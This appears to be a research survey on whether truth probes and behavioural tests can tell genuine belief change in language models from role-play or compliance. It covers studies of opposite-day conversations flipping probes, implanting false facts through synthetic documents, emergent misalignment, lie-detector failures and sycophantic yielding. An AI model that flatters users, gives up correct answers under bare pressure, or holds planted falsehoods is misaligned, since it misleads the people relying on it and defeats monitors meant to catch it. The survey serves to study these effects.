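Most of the experiments so far looked for a correct answer that a model still represented internally even after it stopped stating that answer. Sometimes the truth signal also shifts to favor the wrong answer, and a monitor that relies on the signal would then miss the error. Researchers have produced this effect with short conversations and with further training. They disagree about whether the model has changed its belief or taken on a role, or whether the probe has stopped tracking truth.

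### A direction for factuality

In the Google DeepMind study *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the truth signal in Gemma 3 27B from one exchange to the next. They wrote yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer word. This let them compare how the model represented both answers, whichever one it would have chosen. They then trained a probe on 90% of the questions to find a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers.

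The factuality margin measures how well the probe separates them:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^-$ is the other answer, and $\phi$ is the probe's score in log-odds. If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Unlike the logit margin, this margin doesn't use the model's output scores.

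The first test was a three-exchange conversation. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers, and the script then had Gemma answer two questions wrongly. By the end, the margin on science questions new to the probe was negative, and Gemma's own accuracy on general questions had fallen from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. That is the factual answer in ordinary conversation and the false one on opposite day. The change probably doesn't mean that Gemma now believed that sound travels through space.

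*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why a probe trained only on honest contexts can't avoid this ambiguity. In the paper's game, a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. With rivals, they are always opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the truth and the required answer must add up to exactly 1.

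Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on ally trials then had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still decodable, though the near-zero score alone could easily pass for evidence that the model had hidden or lost it. The second probe had more training data, and it may have read a copy of the truth, which the prompt stated openly.

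Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy, adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training data and labelling the answers by the facts. A direction that tracked only the required answer would misclassify these examples, so the new direction had to rely on something else. They used this more robust direction in their main experiments.

### Conversations that flip the signal

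The robust direction still flipped when Lampinen and colleagues replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each conversation, the margin was negative for questions on its topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions.

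Gemma's own answers changed in a similar pattern. The table shows its accuracy.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness one, because the consciousness questions count the model's denial of having experiences as factual, which is disputable. The effect also spread a little beyond the topic. Gemma made more mistakes about its own identity after a conversation in which it had called itself a god. The stability on general questions is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose the probe's layer partly for its performance on such questions after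 these same conversations. But the pattern was similar in every layer where the probe worked.

When Gemma wrote its own replies to the same user messages from the consciousness conversation, the signal flipped much as it had with the replayed script. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the signal swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

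The researchers also added one more exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but stayed below zero. The margin for general questions fell, which they hadn't expected, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

Openly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the signal, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more. The signal also flipped in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 but changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version. These findings come from a few conversations, and nobody has yet traced the mechanism.

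### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much more stable truth signals when models played historical characters. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they used 15 personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and generic types such as a Renaissance adviser. For each persona they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible substance called the aether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the model adopts Darwin's worldview, its truth signal should rise for the aether claim but not for the claim about the Sun.

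They created the personas in three fairly light ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning adjusted the model's weights using 300 answers written in character.

The model identified as the character in 100% of its answers with the system prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning, and about half with 32 examples.

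Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary true and false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Persona fine-tuning raised the scores by only 0.05 for claims the character would have believed. With prompting and in-context examples, these claims also scored close to the ones the character would have rejected.

The light methods had a small selective effect. They lowered the probe's scores for statements in general, but lowered the scores for the character's own false beliefs the least. Much of this effect may not be specific to the character. In one comparison, 32 examples from the character's life produced a gap of 0.88 log-odds between the character's false beliefs and other false claims. Examples from other characters' lives produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia facts a gap of 0.33. These figures are uncertain because they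 come from layer 30, where the probe couldn't tell true from false statements in chat format.

The models also gave up their characters' beliefs easily. Sturgeon and colleagues got each fine-tuned model to assert a belief and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In their example, the model playing Darwin replied that he was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty about the aether. The model stayed in character while withdrawing the claim, so a retraction doesn't necessarily mean that the model has dropped the role.

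### Training that moves the truth signal

Two more intensive methods changed the signal more. Open Character Training (OCT) starts with a short constitution that describes a character's voice and worldview. A second model writes answers that follow it, and DPO trains the target model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. Finally, the target model trains on descriptions of itself written as the character.

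Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly on unrelated topics as well, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time. They tested this model on false claims about charged topics instead of historical beliefs.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in the truth signal | False claims defended when challenged | False claims used in later reasoning |
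|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shift was 0.28 for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, 0.16 for conspiracy theories, 0.03 for endorsements of violence and 0.01 for everyday facts. It therefore reached well beyond medicine but was strongly concentrated in certain subjects.

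The behavioural results are less specific, because the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including everyday facts, where the truth signal had barely changed. Some of this could be a general tendency to stick to any claim, although Llama defended misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% compared with 35%).

The result for OCT depends heavily on the probe. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, a probe retrained on the new model gave a rise of 0.20 in the character's false beliefs relative to false claims the character would have rejected. The difference was 0.04 with the original model's probe, and 0.39 when the researchers kept that probe's direction but recalibrated its scale. The shift from emergent misalignment is better supported, because the original probe showed an even larger shift than the retrained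 one.

OCT also made Llama deny modern facts unknown to the character's era 37.5 percentage points more often, and the retrained probe gave lower truth scores to true claims that the era would have rejected. The lighter methods didn't lower these scores. The evidence suggests that OCT partly changed what the model represents as true, but the size of the change is hard to determine.

### Facts implanted through synthetic documents

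In *Believe It or Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change a model's beliefs about single facts instead of its whole worldview. One of their false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first described a world in which the false fact was true, then wrote many kinds of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

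The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, ranging from plausible news events to absurdities such as a wrong law of gravity. For comparison, they used system prompts that argued for each fact, choosing the most effective of 20. A third method, which edits particular weights directly, worked poorly.

Prompting and training on synthetic documents both made the model apply the facts indirectly. A model with the cake fact might use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, or take the fact into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. But prompted models often abandoned the fact when they had to reason from first principles or debate another model. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, even when told they had been fine-tuned on something false.

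The most implausible facts were fragile with either method. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking a claim and using it.

A standard truth probe didn't distinguish between the two methods. Slocum and colleagues counted an implanted fact as successful if the probe classified the false version as true and the original version as false. Both methods usually met this standard, except on the most absurd facts. A prompt can therefore reverse how a probe classifies a claim, even when the model will soon abandon that claim under questioning.

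The researchers then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and chose another 20 facts that they didn't implant. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible ones from synthetic documents: all the events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five before it.

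This probe may have detected a trace of the synthetic documents' style, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the other facts. The researchers found that part of what the probe had learned responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

### Why the signal flipped in one study and barely moved in the other

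The studies by Lampinen and Sturgeon differ in their probes, questions, contexts and main models. Lampinen and colleagues probed the word "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer in a conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain statements, then applied them to claims at the end of a user's message, where the model isn't asserting them. This difference probably isn't enough to explain the studies' different results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the claims in the model's own turn.

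Their probe also had no opposite-day examples to separate truth from the expected answer. If Jayabahu's argument is right, the probe should have been easier to flip as a result, but it moved less.

Context length doesn't explain much either. Opposite day took three exchanges, and the scripted argument reversed the signal from one message to the next. Sturgeon and colleagues' 32 biographical examples were longer than opposite day but had only a small effect.

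The difference in questions is a better explanation. Lampinen and colleagues asked about claims that the conversation had just discussed and that the model had endorsed in its replies. A prompt that describes Darwin's era and temperament contains no argument that the aether exists. Slocum and colleagues used prompts that contained arguments for the specific false claim, and these flipped a standard probe in the same Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues used. The stories also contained relevant claims but openly presented them as fiction, which suggests a further condition. The signal seems to flip when the context presents a particular claim as true, and much less when it only suggests a character who would believe it.

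The newer *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It gave models short persona prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asked about facts that the persona would deny. It then placed both the true answer and the persona's false answer after the same prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the persona. Many existing probes failed. One that reads the model's reply when asked whether it has just lied fell from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.33 in Llama 3.3 70B.

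A new probe did much better after training on data that included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, much like the opposite-day examples. It reached 0.976 in Llama and at least 0.900 in the other two models, including Gemma 3 27B, whose signal had flipped in the DeepMind conversations. So a persona prompt alone doesn't necessarily reverse a well-trained probe in that model. However, von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their probe might still fail after the chakras conversation. Running both their probe and Sturgeon and colleagues' probe on that conversation would test the explanation directly.

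### A changed belief, a role or a broken probe

The direction found by Lampinen and colleagues still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it may have stopped tracking truth on the topic of the conversation. They chose the topic questions because the conversation should change the answers, so the false answer was usually also the one that fitted the character. This is the same ambiguity as in Jayabahu's game. The opposite-day examples taught the probe to ignore an explicit instruction to reverse every answer, but not to ignore the view of a character the model was playing.

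Adding chakra questions that the character would answer correctly could help show why the margin flips. If the margin for these questions stayed positive while the margin for the others turned negative, the direction would be following the character's view. If it turned negative for both, the direction would have reversed for the whole topic, which no coherent belief would explain.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried the label-free probe of Burns and colleagues, which often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on general questions. In a separate experiment, they found a direction that normally steered Gemma towards answering "yes". After the chakras conversation, steering along it pushed Gemma towards "no" on chakra questions. The effect of a direction can therefore reverse during a conversation, although they found this one in the activations before the answer, so it isn't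 the factuality direction itself.

A large difference in probe scores between contexts can come from the probe even if the model still represents the truth, and retraining the probe for each context doesn't rule this out. With one set of instructions, Jayabahu compared a retrained probe with one kept fixed from an earlier prompt. Both were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe had an AUC of 0.080 for the truth and the fixed probe had 0.986. In another task the fixed probe did worse, scoring 0.282 compared with 1.000 for a retrained one.

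Lampinen and colleagues favour the idea that the model is playing a role, mainly because the signal changed with each speaker in the scripted argument and partly recovered after one critical exchange. Quick reversals are evidence against a settled belief, but they don't rule out a belief tied to the current conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that even a model's own reasoning can noticeably change the degree of belief inferred from its answers. The signal may also follow whatever answer the model has committed to. In *Not One Belief*, the output of a truth probe trained on the first turn and then frozen moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept.

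Under the grid at the start of this report, the chakras case counts as persuasion, because the internal signal changed and Gemma then answered new questions on the topic differently. But Gemma would show the same pattern if it were playing a role for the length of the conversation. The models that Slocum and colleagues prompted passed the same two tests and still gave up the claim when challenged, so a claim's durability is better evidence of belief than a change in the probe's output.

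Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for internal signs that a model was only going along with a claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag in the prompt, so that the model would treat any tagged fact as true. After training on 10,000 facts, the model presented new tagged facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. The original model sometimes went along with a tagged fact, but it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt.

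They then used the J-lens to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when it processed answers that treated a false tagged fact as true. In the trained model, they were no more prominent than for true facts. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have caused this low reading only by disabling the lens, because in a model trained on documents about a single false fact, the words reappeared when it processed a different falsehood.

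This measure distinguishes the original model's acceptance of a fact from the trained model's, which a standard truth probe might not do. However, the trained model gave up tagged facts under repeated pushback more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did. So a model can show no internal sign of disbelieving a claim and still hold it only weakly.

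## Telling persuasion from compliance

When a model changes its answer about Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney, it has been persuaded only if the internal signal also changes and then affects later answers. Activations alone rarely show whether this has happened, because a probe may track the answer the model is about to give rather than what it believes. Researchers therefore also run behavioural tests. They change who will see the answer, compare the effects of evidence and bare insistence, check whether the model's answers to related questions change too, or add new evidence and measure how far the answer moves.

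### Asking again without the user

To adapt Kelman's unobserved questionnaire to a language model, researchers can keep the user's claim in the conversation and change only who will read the answer. Asking again in a new conversation without the claim is less useful because it removes the argument as well as the audience. A person would still remember the argument, but the model's weights haven't changed, so it will usually answer Canberra again whether or not the user had persuaded it.

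Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran this test on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They added a user's belief in a plausible wrong option to exam questions. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, although a separate check showed that the models could distinguish the two conditions and act on the difference.

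This counts against the idea that models agree in order to please whoever is reading. However, both prompts also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user in both cases. Training could also leave a model with a habit of agreeing whether or not it has an audience, so it would comply in private too.

The audience did matter in the fruit vote run by Bito and colleagues, where most of the models followed the group more often on a named ballot than on a secret one. That vote had no right answer. They point out that most conformity experiments use questions with a right answer, so researchers treat a changed answer as a use of information and seldom vary how public it is. Models may defer for approval mainly when nothing else decides the answer, but this is a guess because the two studies tested different models.

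*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model on the same questions in different social settings. On topics prone to sycophancy, the model agreed with 93% of the statements when the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend, 5% when the prompt was neutral, and 2% when it was told to answer as an expert giving an honest assessment. Its agreement clearly depended on the setting. But under the neutral and expert prompts, the model mostly declined to endorse either side, so its answers didn't reveal a contrary opinion that it had been holding back.

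### Checks inside the conversation

The separate question that Huang and colleagues asked after each persuasive message is a milder form of asking again. It allowed only "Yes" or "No", and the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the first token.

This check can catch a model whose yes-or-no answer has changed even though its reply still argues against the user. Leaving the check out of the conversation history keeps the model from becoming committed to an answer it gave only for the check. However, the persuasive messages are still in the conversation when the model answers, so the check can't distinguish a convinced model from one that is going along with the user.

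The wording of a check can also change what it measures. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer, the models became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Psychologists have found that expressing an attitude tends to have the opposite effect on people, making them hold it more firmly. Under the basic persuasive appeals, Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance on a hate-speech task fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. But Mistral 7B's resistance on general knowledge rose by 36 points.

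In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used probes instead of questions to look for the turning point. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B's activations, using about 100 synthetic dialogues in which the listener was persuaded and about 100 in which the listener was not. They then applied the probe after each turn of other dialogues, including some in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity.

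In one failed attempt, the probe's estimated probability that persuasion had succeeded dropped sharply when the listener refused. It rose again at the end, when the speakers wished each other a nice day, so the probe partly responds to friendliness. Across the human dialogues, the probe was most accurate around the middle, where people usually say whether they will donate, and the later small talk made it less accurate.

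Llama took no part in these dialogues, so the probe detects that a text shows somebody being persuaded, not that Llama's own beliefs have changed. If researchers applied it to a model's own conversations, it would probably give similar results for a compliant "You're right, it's Sydney" and a sincere one. Such probes take little compute, so they could still help find the turns in a large set of conversations that are worth testing more closely.

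### Separating evidence from pressure

A user's opinion is also a piece of evidence, if often a weak one. *BASIL* (2025) therefore measures a model's log-odds for an answer under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The total shift splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{third party}} + \Delta_{\text{user}}$$

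Suppose a model's log-odds for Sydney are −3 when the prompt contains no opinion, −1 when a stranger favours Sydney and 0.5 when the user does. Of the total shift of 3.5, 2 comes from the opinion itself and 1.5 comes from the user holding it. Sycophancy towards the user can explain only the 1.5. That part could also be reasonable if there is reason to trust the user more than the stranger, so *BASIL* also measures how far the resulting probabilities are from those given by Bayes' rule.

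Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison using false claims. Models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, showing some extra deference to the user. But claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools had far more influence. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. For most models, a user who reported a tool's result was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself.

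Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives too much weight to what the user says. If they are right, much of what looks like compliance is persuasion by weak evidence. Their behavioural results fit this reading, but would also fit a model that copies whichever answer the prompt presents with the most authority, without changing any belief.

A finer measure of the shift still doesn't separate persuasion from compliance. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how far a text moves a model's whole distribution of answers towards a target distribution. The score can detect a shift even when the top answer stays the same. But the paper defines persuasion as the power to alter the answer. One of its example contexts tells the model to pretend that Austria's official language is Tagalog, and a model that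 complied would count as persuaded.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, use two kinds of follow-up message to separate two kinds of answer change. Unsupported yielding means giving up a correct answer when the user names a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" Rational updating means correcting a wrong answer after receiving a note with supporting evidence. The two rates are

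$$R_{\text{yield}} = P(\text{wrong after pressure} \mid \text{right before})$$

$$R_{\text{update}} = P(\text{right after evidence} \mid \text{wrong before})$$

A good model would have a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. The table shows averages over four datasets, which cover common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics.

| Model | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the same note as the user's opinion |
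|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models corrected fewer errors when the note began with "I think", which is hard to explain by a special tendency to agree with users.

A high updating rate doesn't prove that a model weighed the evidence. The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that adopts whatever answer the last message supports would score well on updating and badly on yielding. On the fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 91.2% of the time and updated 79.9% of the time, which is about what we would expect from a model that changes its answer whenever it is challenged. Notes that give poor evidence for a wrong answer would help distinguish models that weigh evidence from models that just comply.

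### Why training against yielding can block corrections

Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On the fact-checking dataset, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but also lowered its updating rate by 53.7 points for reference notes and 48.9 points for the user's version. Training the same model to accept evidence raised its updating rate on the mathematics dataset by 15.0 points, but also raised its yielding rate by 11.7 points.

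The trade-off is common, but it doesn't always occur. On obscure facts, training to resist pressure made Llama-3.1-8B yield 41.9 points less often and update 9.6 points more often. Training on both goals together helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both in at least one dataset. Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to begin with, failed to do so in three datasets.

To find out why the two behaviours are hard to separate, Ma and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads by their estimated effect on the answer:

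$$\text{Attr}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(v(f) - v(\varnothing)\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right]$$

Here $v(f)$ is a component's activation after the follow-up message, $v(\varnothing)$ is its activation without one, and $m$ is the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one. A component scores highly if the message changes its activation a lot and $m$ is sensitive to that activation. On the misconceptions dataset, the top 50 neurons for yielding and the top 50 for updating shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. The two top-50 lists of attention heads shared 26 to 35.

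The average shifts in activation also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6. If the same components carry a suggested answer into the model's reply whether or not evidence comes with it, training that weakens those components will reduce answer changes both with and without evidence.

Some of this overlap may be less meaningful than it looks. Both measurements compare conversations with and without a follow-up message, so they include the effects of receiving any second message. Components that write out the final answer will also matter for almost any change of answer. Repeating the analysis with a neutral follow-up would show how much of the overlap is specific to a change of mind.

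Shapira and colleagues provide better causal evidence. Using only examples of users pressuring the model, they looked for weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely without disturbing ordinary ones, and set 1,000 of them to zero. This reduced sycophancy on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and hardly affected general ability. But it made the models less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when the source would have corrected a mistake.

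They then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights and partly on different ones, so training might be able to separate them.

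The trade-off can also make a model that rarely changes its answers look discerning. Shapira and colleagues suggested wrong answers to models on questions they had first answered correctly, and right answers on questions they had first got wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of a credible source's, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Both models followed the user about four fifths as often as the credible source, so by that measure Opus 5 was less responsive to both but no better at discounting the user.

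Huang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini resist persuasion by fine-tuning it on conversations in which models had given in. Its resistance rose from 60.1% to 98.6%. The persuasive messages argued against answers the model had got right, so this figure doesn't show whether the model would still accept a sound correction.

Steering the two behaviours separately has had modest success. On one dataset, Ma and colleagues removed the shared part from each of the two steering directions. Afterwards, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. Steering can also do more harm in a context other than the one where the direction was found. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steering with a direction found in the casual chats barely affected agreement with correct statements in those chats, but cut it from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt.

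### Consequences for later answers and actions

If persuasion has really changed a model's belief, the change should affect more than the answer to one question. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether changed opinions last. The researchers asked models to take a side on a controversial issue, tried to persuade them of the other side, and asked again both immediately and after eight unrelated questions.

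Many opinions changed even without a persuasive tactic. The share that changed and stayed changed was then 52% for GPT-4.1-nano, 33% for Mistral-Nemo and 87% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a tactic such as an appeal to authority raised this share to 63–69% for GPT-4.1-nano and 42–46% for Mistral-Nemo, but lowered it for Llama. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of persuasion unless it exceeds the rate without a tactic. Changes may also persist because the earlier text is still in the conversation, and models tend to stick to answers already in their context.

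Jeong and colleagues then gave persuaded and unpersuaded agents tasks unrelated to the issue. Agents spent 56% longer on web research after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one, and visited 16% more sites. The effect was broadly similar whether or not the agent had changed its opinion, and more easily persuaded agents didn't show reliably larger effects.

The neutral conversation may be the outlier. Agents with no prior conversation took 83 seconds on average, compared with 96 after persuasion and 61 after the neutral conversation, and they visited almost the same number of sites as agents that had been persuaded. Agents ran fewer searches when the prompt stated that they believed a claim than when it stated that they disbelieved it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if belief increased activity. These differences seem to reflect the text in the conversation more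 than a new belief.

An unrelated task is also a poor test, because an opinion on climate engineering has no bearing on how many websites to visit. A better test uses questions whose answers follow from the claim. A model persuaded that Sydney is Australia's capital should also place the parliament and the embassies there. Even then, a model could answer consistently without believing the claim. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, for example, prompted models applied a false fact but dropped it when challenged.

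### What a belief is worth in new evidence

Two models can give the same answer but respond very differently to the next piece of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The paper measures both with coin tosses, where probability theory gives an exact standard.

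Suppose an observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the observer's probability of heads on the next toss is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. One head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to about 51%, because the second is based on more tosses.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues give a model old observations with a proportion $\pi$ of heads, followed by $m$ new ones with a proportion $\kappa$. They repeat this with different proportions and fit the model's estimates to

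$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa$$

The slope $a$ is how much the old proportion still counts and $S$ is how strongly the new one counts. The weight is

$$w = m \times \frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal observer, the uniform prior acts like two extra tosses, one of them heads. The estimate after $n$ old and $m$ new observations is then

$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{1 + n\pi + m\kappa}{2 + n + m}$$

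With 32 old observations and 16 new ones, the denominator is 50. This gives $a = 32/50 = 0.64$ and $S = 16/50 = 0.32$, so

$$w = 16 \times \frac{0.64}{0.32} = 32$$

The formula recovers the number of old observations. A model with $a$ and $S$ both equal to 0.4 would have a weight of 16, meaning that it treated the 32 old observations as if there were only 16. The ratio also corrects for models whose estimates are all too close to 50%, since this shrinks both slopes equally.

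Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, that had to answer without reasoning first. The models received the old evidence either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary of the counts. An ideal observer would give both the same weight. Depending on the model, 64 observations carried the weight of 20 to 53 when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary.

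The weight also depended on the question. The table gives results for four models, asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. Every figure should be 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
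| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Reasoning largely removed the problem in the three models tested with it, which gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. Where a miscount changed the answer, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer that followed from its written count in 179 of 183 cases. The appropriate weight therefore came from the written text. Gemini 4 Argon, a commercial model, also gave them a weight close to 64 with its reasoning mode switched off, so not every model needs to write the counts out. However, nobody outside Google can see what it computes before it replies.

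Another condition used testimony, which is closer to what a user offers. The prompt gave a source's track record and then its claim about the coin. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the claim at all after 16 new observations, as if it had been an instruction. When asked about the next toss, it gave the same claim as much weight as 54 observations. A single follow-up question could therefore make a model look either immovable or open to evidence, depending on which question is asked.

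### Steered beliefs under new evidence

The same method can test a belief that researchers have inserted directly into a model. Li and colleagues took the average difference between the model's activations for coin-toss records with 75% heads and those with 25% heads. They added it once, at the end of a record of 16 tosses. In most configurations, this changed the model's prediction about as much as a real difference in the record would have.

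Sixteen new observations then undid most of the steered change in belief in the two smallest models. Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of it and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, whereas both kept more than 40% of a belief that came from a real record. A neutral passage of the same length didn't weaken the steered belief, so the new evidence caused the loss. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the steered belief lasted at least as well as one from a real record. Most of that model's layers carry information forward differently, but the test included only one such model, so the design may not explain the result.

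Li and colleagues propose that each time a model answers, it re-estimates from the text how much evidence supports a belief, rather than storing that estimate. A steered belief would then be fragile because the text contains nothing to support it. To test this, they stopped Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record when it answered. The record's influence on the model's prediction fell to 34% of normal, and the weight fell to 29%.

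This makes the test harder to apply when a user insists that Sydney is Australia's capital. A belief formed by persuasion should weaken under contrary evidence at a rate that fits the strength of its original support, but these models got the rate wrong even when nobody was pressing them. An unusual weight on the user's claim is therefore a sign of compliance only if the model gives the same claim a more normal weight when it comes from a neutral source. Evidence about capital cities also has no natural unit like a coin toss, so researchers would have to compare responses to matched pieces of counterevidence.

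### An invented example

In an invented example, a model answers that Australia's capital is Canberra. The user insists that it is Sydney, and the model keeps its answer. The user then adds that parliament voted last month to move the capital and that the move has taken effect. The model now answers Sydney.

The model may have believed the news, deferred to the user, or copied the city named in the latest message. These explanations predict different answers to further questions, each asked in a separate copy of the conversation.

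| Follow-up | Believed the news | Defers to the user | Copies the latest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a private grader will see the answer | Sydney | Canberra, unless deference is a habit | Sydney |
| A third party reports the vote instead of the user | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney |
| What was the capital in 2010? | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
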